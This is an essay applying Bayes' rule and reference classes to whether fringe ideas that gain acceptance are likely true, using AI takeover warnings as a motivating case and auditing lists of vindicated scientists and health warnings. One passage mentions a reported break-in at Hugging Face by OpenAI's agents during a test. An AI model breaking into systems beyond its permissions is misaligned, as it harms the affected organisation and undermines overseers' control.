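# Reference classes and likelihood ratios for fringe ideas that gained acceptance

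## What acceptance would have to show

Some ideas that most experts once rejected are now textbook science, though many others have stayed rejected. Geologists ridiculed continental drift, the hypothesis that the continents move, through the first half of the twentieth century, then accepted it in the late 1960s. When experts begin to take seriously an idea they used to dismiss, people often conclude from the change that the idea is probably true. The strength of that argument depends on how often fringe ideas are true and how much more often the true ones win acceptance than the false ones.

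The argument often comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls a 2015 conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers). Matthews left fearing that speculation about AI was distracting them from global poverty and animal welfare, and said so in print. Eleven years later, Matthews calls that dismissal an obvious mistake and trusts the people who were already worried about AI "much, much more". A commenter on the article wanted to extend the same trust to researchers who think AI systems may have welfare of their own, since that idea sounds as implausible now as transformative AI did in 2015.

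Matthews concedes only that AI deserved attention and that it improved much faster than most institutions expected. This is weaker than the AI takeover claim, which is that AI systems could take control from humanity or destroy it. A good record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to listen to the forecasters on takeover, but it does not settle whether they are right.

### Fringe, acceptance and truth

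A fringe idea is a claim that most relevant experts reject or ignore at a stated time. The date matters because a claim's standing can change when its truth doesn't. Continental drift, for example, was fringe in 1930 and mainstream by 1970. Laura Gradowski's *Fringe Theories* (2024) gives three measures of how fringe a theory is, none of which depends on whether it is true. They are how little the theory appears in its discipline's peer-reviewed journals, whether it emphasizes anomalies or reinterprets familiar data, and how many of seven norms of method it breaks. Those norms include having a plausible mechanism and a proposer with the relevant training.

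Dutch, in *Science and Pseudoscience*, grades ideas by their odds of being right instead. Heliocentric astronomy sits at 10,000:1 in favour, the Loch Ness monster at 100:1 against, and creationism at 10,000:1 against. The chart illustrates well how gradually ideas range from likely to unlikely, but it would make a bad definition of "fringe" here. If "fringe" means "at least 100:1 against", then by definition at most about one fringe idea in a hundred is true, and no historical evidence could correct that figure.

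Rejecting an idea also differs from ignoring it. In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, Alexander (2015) reports looking into AI risk around 2007 and finding that established AI experts mostly weren't worried, but that none of them had considered the matter and decided against it. They worked on other things. Experts on vaccines and autism, by contrast, have all formed the opinion that vaccines don't cause autism. Neglected ideas are presumably true more often than ideas that specialists have examined and rejected, though Alexander admits that experts also ignore some cranks because refuting them isn't worth the trouble.

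Acceptance means endorsement by a named group, whether experts, the press, the public or governments. The group must be named because different groups can hold quite different views at the same time. Alexander pictures a pyramid with specialist researchers at the top, then the wider field, then the bodies that write guidelines and curricula, then journalists and working practitioners, and the general public at the base. Alexander's impression is that psychiatric researchers in the 1990s treated the serotonin theory of depression as one partial hypothesis, while some journalists and prescribing doctors passed on a much simpler story.

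Acceptance also comes by degrees within a single group. *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI safety researcher's memoir, describes colleagues who at first mocked the idea of human extinction from AI, and by about 2016 treated it with polite respect but showed no further interest. Over the same period, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, moved from something like "this is nonsense" to calling it a valid concern that a few people should think about while everyone else dealt with more pressing problems. Gradowski's distinction between tolerating a theory and believing it applies here. Tolerating a theory means letting others pursue it without interference, and the question of whether to tolerate it only comes up for theories one does not believe.

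Even people at the worried end of the debate often give probabilities well short of certainty. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives "maybe 20%" to AI misalignment ending normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Neither figure implies that the outcome is more likely than not. Such odds can still justify alarm, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) illustrates by imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe with the next generation of aircraft. A count of people who take the worry seriously will therefore include many who think the catastrophe probably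 won't happen.

An idea can also be partly true. The journalist Gary Taubes argued that low-carbohydrate diets could solve the obesity epidemic. Alexander thinks that main theory has fared badly, but notes that nutrition scientists have since become less worried about dietary cholesterol and fat and more worried about sugar, much as Taubes wanted. A scorer could count Taubes as right or wrong depending on which of his claims they chose. Warnings can be partly true too, since a technology can do serious harm without ending civilisation.

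The verdict on an idea (the later judgement that it was true or false) also needs some basis other than the idea's acceptance. For continental drift, geologists had evidence that the sea floor spreads. If becoming mainstream is enough to make an idea count as true, then every accepted idea is true by definition and the exercise is circular.

### Bayes' rule and a thousand ideas

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives it in odds form, which for the present question comes to:

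**odds of truth after acceptance = odds of truth before acceptance × likelihood ratio**

Odds of 1:4 mean one true idea for every four false ones, a probability of one in five. The likelihood ratio is the share of true ideas that gain acceptance divided by the share of false ideas that do.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an example in which one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:4 by 3 gives 3:4, so a positive result raises the chance that a patient is sick from 20% to 43%, which still leaves the patient more likely to be healthy.

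The same reasoning applies to fringe ideas, with acceptance as the positive test. In an invented population of 1,000 fringe ideas, 20 are true. Experts eventually accept half of the true ideas and 5% of the false ones.

| | Gain acceptance | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| False | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The likelihood ratio is 50% over 5%, or 10, so a true idea is ten times as likely to be accepted as a false one. But false ideas outnumbered true ones by 49 to 1 at the start, so they still outnumber them by 49 to 10 among the accepted ideas. Only 10 of the 59 accepted ideas, or 17%, are true.

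People easily confuse the likelihood ratio (10) with the share of accepted ideas that are true (17%). The ratio means that true ideas win acceptance ten times as often as false ones, but an accepted idea in this population is still nearly five times as likely to be false as true. Acceptance does raise the chance that an idea is true from 2% to 17%, so someone who had dismissed the idea has good reason to reconsider it.

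The original dismissal doesn't affect this calculation, because experts dismissed all 1,000 ideas, true and false alike. Gradowski quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan making the same point, that people laughed at Fulton and Columbus "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown".

The table below shows how the share of accepted ideas that are true depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The rows give the base rate, which is the share of ideas in the population that are true, and the columns give the likelihood ratio.

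| Base rate | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |
| 2% | 1% | 4% | 17% | 51% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 53% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 46% | 81% | 96% |

With the likelihood ratio fixed at 10, the probability that an accepted idea is true ranges from 2% to 81%, depending only on the base rate. Two people can therefore agree on how well experts sort true ideas from false ones and still disagree about whether an accepted idea is likely to be true. In the column for 0.5, acceptance is evidence against an idea, because the group accepts false ideas more readily than true ones, for instance because the false ones make better stories.

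How experts treat false ideas affects the ratio more than one might expect. Suppose the experts in the invented population accepted all 20 true ideas but still accepted 49 false ones. The share of accepted ideas that were true would rise only to 29%. If they still missed half the true ideas but accepted 5 false ones instead of 49, the share would reach 67%. Stories of vindicated outsiders bear on the table's row for true ideas, where improvement would raise the share less.

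### When acceptance carries little information

Some kinds of acceptance have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares two resignation posts. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, which warned about the race to superintelligence, drew over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to a public already angry about data centres, and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread both true and false claims. If 20 of 1,000 ideas are true and cascades spread 5% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, then 1 true idea and 49 false ones gain acceptance, and the share that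 are true is still 2%.

Acceptance can also repeat evidence that an observer has already counted. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, argues mainly from events, above all the break-in at the technology company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test. Such events are direct evidence about AI risk, which anyone can weigh without asking who has changed their mind. If some experts changed their minds because of the break-in, an observer who raises the odds for the break-in and again, in full, for those experts has counted the same evidence twice.

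Acceptance that everyone expected is also weak evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a familiar pattern in which a new AI model impresses people and leaves many of them much more worried about AI risk. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they expected it, most of that worry should have come earlier. The invented population shows why. Before its outcome is known, an idea has a 59 in 1,000 chance of being accepted, which would raise its probability of being true to 17%, and a 941 in 1,000 chance of not being accepted, which would lower it to about 1% (10 of 941). Weighted by those chances, the average is 2%, the same as the starting probability. Any possible rise has to be balanced by a possible fall, so someone who was certain that experts would accept the idea whether or not it was true has no reason to change their estimate when they do.

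### Why both numbers need a reference class

The invented population came with its numbers. For a real idea, someone has to get them from past cases, and the cases they treat as comparable are the reference class. Medicine also needs reference classes. Harvard's *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's* works through an example of 100 patients with a tick bite and suspected Lyme disease. The starting odds apply to patients of that kind and would be far too high for people picked at random. The likelihood ratio also has to come from patients, because finding out how often a test is wrong requires trying it on people whose condition can be established some other way.

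For fringe ideas, then, the reference class supplies the base rate (the share of such ideas that were true) and both halves of the likelihood ratio (the share of true ideas that won acceptance and the share of false ones that did). Some of these shares are hard to measure. Gradowski grants that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, but replies that failure proves little when scientists refuse to investigate. In the invented population, her point concerns the 10 true ideas that never gain acceptance, which a historian can't tell apart from the 931 false ideas that also never gain it. If there are more such true ideas than anyone realises, the base rate is higher than the record suggests, and the share of true ideas that win acceptance is lower.

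The reference class also has to be defined before any cases are counted. In *How Common Are Science Failures?*, Alexander proposes that people who are not climatologists base their starting view of climate change on how often whole scientific fields go badly wrong for political or conformist reasons, and says the first step is to define which failures count. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a LessWrong post, shows how the estimate depends on the class. It rates a contrarian's chances of being right as not very different from those of a weak science such as macroeconomics, but calls a prediction almost certainly wrong if it belongs with scientific-sounding doomsday forecasts such as Paul Ehrlich's on overpopulation.

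The AI takeover claim fits at least three reference classes, and people have put it in each. As a scientific hypothesis, it belongs with continental drift and other proposals that specialists neglected or scorned. Alexander treats it roughly this way, listing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence beside heterodox research on parenting and antidepressants. As a catastrophe warning, it belongs with the forecasts that Ben Landau-Taylor collects in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), from the interwar fear that bombing would wipe out civilisation to the famines Ehrlich expected in the 1970s. Landau-Taylor thinks the public appetite for such stories is far greater than the number of real apocalypses could justify. In Bayesian terms, this means a low base rate of true warnings and a high rate of acceptance for false ones.

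A social movement has also taken up the claim, and Wennerberg recounts that protesters have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Movements win by changing laws and opinions, and much of what they ask for is a matter of values, so it is not obvious what belongs in the row marked "true" for this claim.

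## Lists of vindicated and discredited ideas

People who argue about fringe ideas usually take their past cases from lists, and the people who write the lists usually pick cases by how they turned out, which is hindsight sampling. For example, the journalist Matt Kaplan's 2026 book *I Told You So!* has the subtitle "Scientists Who Were Ridiculed, Exiled, and Imprisoned for Being Right", so an idea could get into it only by turning out to be true. Even if every entry in such a list is accurate, readers can't learn from it how many similar ideas failed.

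### Lists of vindications

According to The Tech's *Science journalist Matt Kaplan presents historical cases of pushback against scientific breakthroughs* (2026), Kaplan's cases range from Galileo to Katalin Karikó, whose research on messenger RNA led to Covid vaccines. Publishers Weekly's review of *I Told You So!* highlights Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who found in the 1840s that childbed fever largely disappeared when doctors washed their hands.

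Galileo and Semmelweis also appear in a list by the news site Quartz of 20 ideas that scientists first dismissed and later accepted. The list contains fewer than 20 distinct cases of such ideas. Continental drift and plate tectonics have separate entries, though the second is the theory that vindicated the first. The entry on Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped reveal the structure of DNA, is about a scientist who didn't get the credit, and Quartz acknowledges that nobody had rejected her idea. On heliocentrism, Quartz attributes the main resistance to the Catholic Church and thinks most working astronomers already found the case compelling, so the idea may not have been fringe among experts by Galileo's time. The entry on germ theory credits Semmelweis with proposing it, but also says he persuaded nobody because germ theory did not yet exist.

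Quartz does warn readers that rejected ideas usually turn out to be wrong, but people who cite such lists often leave the warning out. Critics call the result the Galileo gambit. Orac (2017), in *The Galileo Gambit*, complains of quacks who treat rejection by the medical establishment as a sign that their science must have merit. The science writer Matt Ridley describes the mistake as reversing a probability. Even if most scientific geniuses were once heretics, it doesn't follow that a heretic is likely to be a genius. Ridley compares the mistake to the paediatrician Roy Meadow's rule that three sudden infant deaths in one family mean murder. Several natural deaths in one family are rare, but so are several murders. In the invented population of 1,000 fringe ideas, only 2% are true, even though every true idea was once fringe.

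A list of vindications can still support the more modest argument that scientists should tolerate fringe theories. Gradowski makes this argument, pointing out that ridicule delayed important research on many theories that are now mainstream. The argument requires some vindicated ideas whose delay did real harm and a view about the downsides of tolerance, but it doesn't require true fringe ideas to be common.

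*They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a blog post by a physicist at the University of Richmond, says that "to a truly excellent approximation" the scientific establishment never spends years ridiculing a lone genius who turns out to be right. The physicist could think of only one possible modern exception, Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, and admitted to knowing essentially nothing about that history. Einstein doesn't qualify, because other physicists took his ideas seriously almost at once. Quartz found 20 cases. The two sources may still agree on the historical facts, since the count depends on how long and how harshly experts have to reject an idea before it qualifies.

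### Ten names from Beaty's list

The best-known list of this kind, by William Beaty of the website Science Hobbyist, collects scientists who were ridiculed by their colleagues and later vindicated. It was spreading widely online in 2017 when Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries. The table gives his results, from Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*. A zero means he gave no credit for the entry.

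| Entry | Beaty's claim | Alexander's finding | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius | Chemists thought his charged atoms were crazy | His examiners had doubts, but top chemists competed to work with him | 0 |
| Alfvén | Astronomers derided his work on plasma for decades | They ignored it for thirty years, and it was mostly correct | 1 |
| Baird | The Royal Society called his television a swindle | No record of this; one witness remembered amazement | 0 |
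| Bakker | Everyone knew that dinosaurs were cold-blooded | His own professor at Yale already disagreed | 0 |
| Bardeen and Brattain | Their boss stopped their transistor work | Beaty admits getting part of the story wrong | 0 |
| Bretz | Geologists scorned his great flood for decades | Basically right | 1 |
| Chandrasekhar | Eddington destroyed the standing of his black hole theory | Bohr and Pauli quietly backed him, and honours followed | ½ |
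| Chladni | Scientists thought meteorites were a peasant superstition | True of meteorites, but Chladni won the argument within about ten years | ½ |
| Crick and Watson | Their superiors told them to drop DNA | Beaty's own entry says "not ridiculed" | 0 |
| Doppler | Physicists bitterly opposed him for two decades | No sign of this in several short biographies | 0 |

The scores add up to 3 out of 10, and Alexander concludes that "only a third" of these people fit the pattern. Most of the others faced doubt only briefly, were still respected in their field for other work, or belonged to a sizeable minority that already held the view. Alexander estimates that recognition took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

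Beaty's list is nearly alphabetical, so there is no obvious reason for the first ten names to be better or worse than the rest. But ten is a small sample. If 3 of the 10 fit, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole list that fits is about 7% to 65%.

J Harlen Bretz, the clearest success, argued that an enormous flood had carved the "scablands" of eastern Washington state. Geologists of the time held that landscapes change gradually, and they treated his idea as heresy. By Beaty's account, the scorn lasted for decades, and Bretz was completely vindicated by the 1950s. Beaty also reports Bretz saying that his enemies had all died.

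Alexander most likely got the entry on Christian Doppler wrong. In 1842 Doppler worked out that the frequency of a wave changes when its source and the observer move towards or away from each other. Alexander, relying on short online biographies, wrote that Doppler became head of a physics institute in Vienna and died about as prestigious and beloved as a physicist can get. Nolte (2020) gives a much less happy account in *The fall and rise of the Doppler effect*. In January 1852 the mathematician Joseph Petzval attacked the theory at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, arguing that no great science could come from a few lines of algebra. In May about 60 people came to hear the two men argue. In October, with Doppler too ill to attend, the academy declared the theory false. Ten days later Doppler lost the directorship of the institute, and four months after that he died in Venice.

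The academy reached this verdict seven years after a successful test. In June 1845 the Dutch scientist Christoph Buys Ballot put trumpeters on a moving railway car, and musicians beside the track heard the note a half-tone high as the car approached and a half-tone low as it receded. Petzval had confused a source moving past a listener with a wind blowing past both. The physicist Ernst Mach cleared up the confusion in papers of 1860 and 1861, but opponents contested the principle for another 20 years, according to Schuster's *Josef Maximilian Petzval* (2017). For light, the evidence that convinced most scientists came only in 1868, when William Huggins reported shifted lines in the spectrum of Sirius. Beaty's "two decades" therefore looks about right.

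Nolte cites Schuster's biography of Doppler, so the two accounts are not independent. Illness may explain Doppler's dismissal as well as the vote does, because his successor as director, Andreas von Ettingshausen, was one of the few members who had defended the theory. Doppler was also partly wrong. His paper on double stars assumed that a star's motion would visibly change its overall colour, which it doesn't. Petzval said his criticism was aimed at the theory behind that paper. A strict scorer could therefore give Doppler a full point for the principle or half a point for the paper.

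Commenters on Alexander's essay challenged two other scores. One objected that the entry on Eddington's quarrel with Chandrasekhar deserves no points, because the quarrel concerned the maximum mass of white dwarf stars and other physicists developed the theory of black holes. Another had the impression that astronomers shunned Alfvén mainly for a theory of the universe that later measurements contradict. Accepting both objections and leaving Doppler at zero lowers the total to 1.5, while rejecting both and giving Doppler a full point raises it to 4.

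Much of this disagreement is about what counts as fringe. Alexander wanted lone geniuses who suffered long rejection. If it is enough that most experts at the time rejected or neglected an idea, Chladni's idea about meteorites fully qualifies in 1794. Doppler's principle qualifies in Vienna in 1852, though perhaps not in Paris, where Hippolyte Fizeau had proposed the same effect for light in 1848. In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, Alexander reports a similar dispute over the diet writer Gary Taubes, in which readers argued much more about how contrarian Taubes was than about how correct he was.

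Beaty posted a reply to the audit, and Alexander answered it. The entries suggest one defence, that Beaty was collecting cases of obstruction as well as ridicule, such as a manager ordering a researcher to stop. Beaty also did not think that mavericks are usually right. In a 2001 exchange on a physics mailing list, Beaty wished for a longer list of famous failures and warned that a science with no room for mavericks would lose its few Galileos along with its "masses of Blondlots". René Blondlot was the French physicist who announced N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist.

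Alexander also warns that someone who defends scientific consensus can explain away any counterexample. The defender can say that experts who used to be wrong have since corrected themselves, and that if a few leading scientists now dissent, a correction has begun. Alexander's support for the consensus comes mostly from personal experience in six areas, including AI risk, and Alexander admits that one person's impression of what experts think may not be reliable.

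Even if the audit had confirmed that experts really rejected every idea on Beaty's list, that would be little evidence about whether the next fringe idea is true. The list includes only ideas that later won acceptance, so the audit could not measure how many true ideas are never accepted, and it did not examine false ideas. The ten-year average has the same limitation because it leaves out true ideas that have not yet been accepted.

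### Lists of abandoned beliefs

In *Thaler's Question*, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler (2010) asked scientists and writers to name scientific beliefs that people had held for a long time and that were already known to be wrong. Several contributors named the theory that stress causes stomach ulcers and the belief that the continents stay put.

The ulcer and continental drift stories also appear on lists of vindicated ideas. Quartz presents the first as a triumph for Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who traced ulcers to a bacterium, and the second as a triumph for Wegener. Combining lists of vindicated and discredited ideas would therefore count each event twice, as both a vindicated idea and a discredited one. The discredited belief was usually orthodox from the start. Estimating how often experts wrongly accept fringe ideas requires cases in which a claim began outside the mainstream,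 won experts over and then turned out to be false.

Lists of discredited ideas can be wrong about what people once believed. Thaler offered the flat Earth as a sample answer, and three contributors objected that educated people have known that the Earth is round since ancient Greece.

Charles C. Mann argues in Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* that complete reversals are rare and happen mostly in two settings. One is a young field whose instruments have only just become good enough to test its assumptions. Particle physics arguably had its last complete reversal in the 1950s, when an experiment showed that the force behind radioactive decay distinguishes left from right. The other is a question with political stakes, such as whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. If Mann is right, a reversal rate taken from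 nineteenth-century medicine would be too high for a mature science today, and a list that mixes centuries will hide the difference.

Mann also describes a false idea that gained acceptance outside science. In the late nineteenth century, railway companies and a University of Nebraska scientist promoted the theory that ploughing the dry Great Plains would bring more rain. The geologist John Wesley Powell and other researchers disagreed. Settlers believed the promoters, and many fled when drought came in the 1890s. The case therefore counts as an accepted error for the public but not for Powell's colleagues.

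Mann's history of neural networks shows how much a list can depend on when it was written. In the 1960s AI researchers had high hopes for the perceptron, an early neural network. A 1969 critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert ended the enthusiasm, but perceptrons later developed into the networks behind today's language models. A historian who would have listed the perceptron as discredited in 1975 might list it as vindicated now.

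Science News' *These are science's Top 10 erroneous results* comes closer to what is missing. It includes only wrong conclusions that attracted a lot of attention before other scientists refuted them, such as a 2010 report of bacteria that used arsenic in place of phosphorus and a supposed new form of water from the 1960s. It leaves out fraud, statistical flukes and ideas that flopped. The results it lists were also not necessarily accepted. The arsenic result, for example, never reached the textbooks.

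Failed ideas are the largest group, with 931 of the 1,000 ideas in the invented population, but few people keep a record of them. Michael Nielsen's *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* collects beliefs that most of a scientist's contemporaries thought completely misguided and that never caught on. It includes only beliefs held by exceptional scientists after 1900. Most ordinary failures are thrown away and never counted. Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy* describes envelopes stuffed with manuscripts, some of them hundreds of pages long, from strangers who claimed to have solved the mystery of everything.

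### A search for failures of consensus

In 2014, Alexander tried to estimate how often experts are wrong. *How Common Are Science Failures?* sets four conditions for a failure. It must date from after 1900 and involve a theory fundamental to a whole field. Scientists must have stubbornly resisted a correct, well-known alternative that a large group, mostly outside the scientific establishment, was promoting for roughly the right reasons. Everyone must also now agree that the scientists were wrong.

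Alexander could think of three failures. The first was Lysenkoism, the theory of heredity that the Soviet government imposed on its biologists while it dismissed or arrested geneticists. The second was Freudian psychoanalysis, which dominated psychiatry from about 1930 to 1980. The third was the strong form of behaviourism, which holds that thoughts and emotions do not exist. Alexander then assumed that science has about fifty fields of similar importance, each with about five major theories over the century. That makes 250 opportunities for failure, so three failures give a rate of 1.2%. Adding three more that Alexander suspected but declined to name raises the rate to 2.4%. If those three are only half of the failures still undetected, the total is nine and the rate is 3.6%.

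The 250 is a guess, and so is the assumption that Alexander would have heard of most failures. A commenter pointed out that two of the three come from the field Alexander knows best, and that the third is famous partly because an enemy government was responsible. Under Alexander's assumptions, psychiatry and psychology together would have ten opportunities and two failures, a rate of 20%, while the other 48 fields would have 240 opportunities and one failure, a rate of 0.4%. Psychology may really be that much worse, and Alexander does call it a much fuzzier science than climatology. But Alexander is a psychiatrist and may just be more likely to notice failures in psychiatry. If every field failed as often as those two, there would be 50 failures in the 250 opportunities, most of them unknown to Alexander.

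Scorers can disagree even about famous cases. Quartz counts Freud as vindicated because later research confirmed that much mental processing happens outside awareness, though it didn't confirm the specific mechanisms he proposed. Alexander credits psychoanalysis with the same insight but calls the rest a giant mistake.

The 1.2% is an estimate of how often a field's dominant theory is badly wrong, whether or not the theory began as a fringe idea. Many dominant theories were never fringe, and the failure rate among those that were could be much higher. The figure is useful to someone who wonders whether to trust climatologists, but it can't be used as the share of false fringe ideas that experts accept, which was 5% in the invented population.

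### What each kind of sample can recover

The true numbers for the invented population are known, so it can be used to show what can and cannot be learned from these ways of collecting cases. Experts accepted 10 of the 20 true ideas (50%) and 49 of the 980 false ones (5%), so the likelihood ratio was 10, and 17% of the accepted ideas were true.

A historian who collects only vindications will find the 10 true ideas that won acceptance. If the experts had also accepted 490 of the false ideas, half of them, just as they accepted half of the true ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and acceptance would be no evidence that an idea was true. If they had accepted only 5 false ideas, the ratio would be 98. The historian's list would contain the same 10 ideas in both cases, and studying each one more carefully would not reveal the ratio.

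Adding a list of accepted errors helps only if both lists are equally complete. Quartz lists 20 vindications and Science News lists 10 errors, but the editors chose those totals because they are round numbers, so the ratio doesn't show that two thirds of such ideas are true.

A more systematic historian might draw one random sample from the ideas that experts accepted and another from the ideas they didn't, then check which were true. Among the accepted ideas there would be 10 true ones for every 49 false, and among the rest 10 for every 931. Dividing the first odds by the second gives what statisticians call an odds ratio:

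**(10/49) ÷ (10/931) = 19**

The odds ratio of 19 is nearly twice the likelihood ratio because it compares the odds of being true for accepted ideas with those for unaccepted ideas, while Bayes' rule starts from the odds for all 1,000 ideas. The odds are lower among unaccepted ideas, so comparing against them makes acceptance look like stronger evidence. Using 19 in Bayes' rule by mistake would raise the starting odds of 1:49 to 19:49, giving an accepted idea a 28% chance of being true instead of the correct 17%.

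The gap grows as experts accept a larger share of true ideas. If they accepted 90% of the true ideas and 9% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio would still be 10, but the odds ratio would be 91. When experts rarely accept either kind of idea, the two ratios are nearly equal.

This historian can get the 17% directly from a random sample of accepted ideas, without Bayes' rule. But applying the result to another group of ideas with a different base rate requires the likelihood ratio. To calculate that, the historian also needs to know what fraction of all fringe ideas win acceptance. The fraction is 59 in 1,000 in this example, but nobody knows it for real fringe ideas because nobody has counted the discarded manuscripts.

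The other systematic approach is to sample by truth. The historian takes the 20 true ideas and a random 20 of the false ones, then looks up whether experts accepted each one. They accepted 10 of the true ideas and, on average, 1 of the false ones. Dividing 1/2 by 1/20 gives the correct likelihood ratio of 10. But the sample can't be used to estimate the base rate, because the historian chose to make half of it true. In the sample, 10 of the 11 accepted ideas (91%) are true, which is far too high an estimate of the chance that an accepted fringe idea is true. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a test on equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

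Sampling real ideas by whether they are true is also hard, because historians can't easily tell a true idea that experts never accepted from a false one.

### Unequal memory

Real historians, unlike the one described so far, can't find every case. They work from what people remembered and wrote down, and people don't remember successes and failures equally well. Science News notes that textbooks, Nobel lectures and lists of milestones can make science look like a steady advance, although every big discovery has its dead ends and wrong answers. A participant in Beaty's mailing-list exchange observed that wrong crazy ideas tend to disappear once sceptics have dealt with them. One of the classic collections of scientific errors is a 1953 talk by the Nobel-winning chemist Irving Langmuir. *Langmuir's talk on Pathological Science* (1968) explains that the talk reached readers only through a transcript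 that General Electric circulated fifteen years later.

Suppose that people remember 90% of the vindications in the invented population but only 20% of the accepted errors. They then remember 9 of the 10 true ideas that experts accepted and 9.8 of the 49 false ones. About 48% of the remembered accepted ideas are true, compared with 17% of all accepted ideas.

The share is distorted because people remember vindications and errors at different rates. If they remembered 20% of each, they would have 2 vindications and 9.8 errors, and the share would still be 17%. Because they remember 90% of vindications and only 20% of errors, the odds of truth among the remembered ideas are 4.5 times too high. The likelihood ratio is inflated by the same factor. A historian who knew that there had been 20 true and 980 false ideas, but relied on memory for which of them experts accepted, would count 45% of the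 true ideas and 1% of the false ones as accepted, and so would get a ratio of 45 instead of 10.

The 90% and the 20% are invented, like the rest of the population, and people can also remember accepted errors better than vindications. Lysenkoism is notorious, while Arrhenius's idea of charged atoms became ordinary chemistry so quickly that few people think of it as a vindication. If people remembered 90% of the accepted errors and 20% of the vindications, only about 4% of the remembered ideas would be true, and experts would seem far more gullible than they are. The direction of the bias probably depends on who is remembering, since a profession that writes its own textbooks has reason to forget its mistakes and its critics have reason to record them.

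## Samples chosen before the verdict was known

A researcher can avoid hindsight sampling by choosing cases before checking how they turned out. Some researchers use a list that someone else drew up years earlier. Others set a rule, such as to include every article in certain journals that promised a new treatment, and keep every case that fits. Either way, a forgotten failure is as likely to be included as a famous success.

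Choosing the sample before the verdict is known removes only one bias. The rule for choosing it may still favour true ideas or false ones, and the person who later decides what was true may be partisan. Three studies come close to this design, covering health warnings, claims that newspapers called a scientific consensus, and promising medical discoveries. None sampled fringe ideas specifically, so their percentages can't serve as base rates for them.

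### Thirty-one health warnings

Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public alarms about technology grew out of a project that found more than 200 such episodes in the news since the Second World War. Lawless chose 45 for detailed study. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur re-examined 31 of these, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971, and judged which had been right. They included warnings about thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, oral contraceptives and the flavouring MSG, according to the notice for a seminar Mazur gave, Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). According to the summary of his research grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, Mazur planned to re-evaluate the existing cases with decades of hindsight and then search them for features that distinguished the true warnings from the false.

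Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true (58%) and 13 false. If the 31 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 39% to 75%. But although Lawless meant his cases to be representative, he chose them without firm criteria and already knew how some had turned out. By 1977, for example, it was well known that thalidomide caused birth defects. If Lawless was twice as likely to pick a true warning as a false one, 41% of the health warnings he was choosing from were true.

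Mazur judged each case by what scientists had learned in the thirty years since. He expected objections, because opponents of a technology usually rate its risks higher than its supporters do. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001), from the same project, shows how he did this. So many writers on fluoridated water want to promote or discredit it that a researcher can find a report of almost any effect. Mazur therefore preferred strong studies to anecdotes and anomalies, and considered the source's credibility.

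For fluoride he relied mostly on a 1993 review by a committee of the US National Research Council. More than 50 studies had looked for a link between fluoridated water and cancer in people, and the committee found no credible evidence of one. Campaigners had publicised an analysis of American cities that showed a link, but it didn't adjust properly for age, and cities with older residents have more cancer deaths.

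The committee also confirmed that fluoride can stain or pit teeth, and it found the evidence on hip fractures inconsistent. A judge who counted stained teeth as harm to health could therefore call the warning true, even though one who asked only about cancer would call it false. Mazur also thinks health officials were reckless to recommend fluoridation nationwide as early as they did. They had crude comparisons between communities, and examinations of children in one city who had drunk fluoridated water for three or four years. Some objectors were sensibly cautious, whatever later studies found.

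### Where the true warnings came from

Mazur's clearest finding is that warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. This ratio compares the share of true warnings in two groups, so it isn't a likelihood ratio. The table below uses an invented split of the 31 cases to show how the two ratios differ.

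| | Scientific source | Other source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| False | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 31 |

In this example, 81% of the scientists' warnings are true, compared with 33% of the others, so the scientists are right 2.4 times as often. Scientists gave 13 of the 18 true warnings (72%) and 3 of the 13 false ones (23%), so the likelihood ratio for a scientific source is about 3.

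Part of the pattern may come from how Mazur judged the warnings. Orthodox institutions issued some of them, and similar institutions wrote the reviews he used to decide which warnings were true. If scientists are more willing to confirm each other's warnings than a campaigner's, the gap between the sources will look wider than it is.

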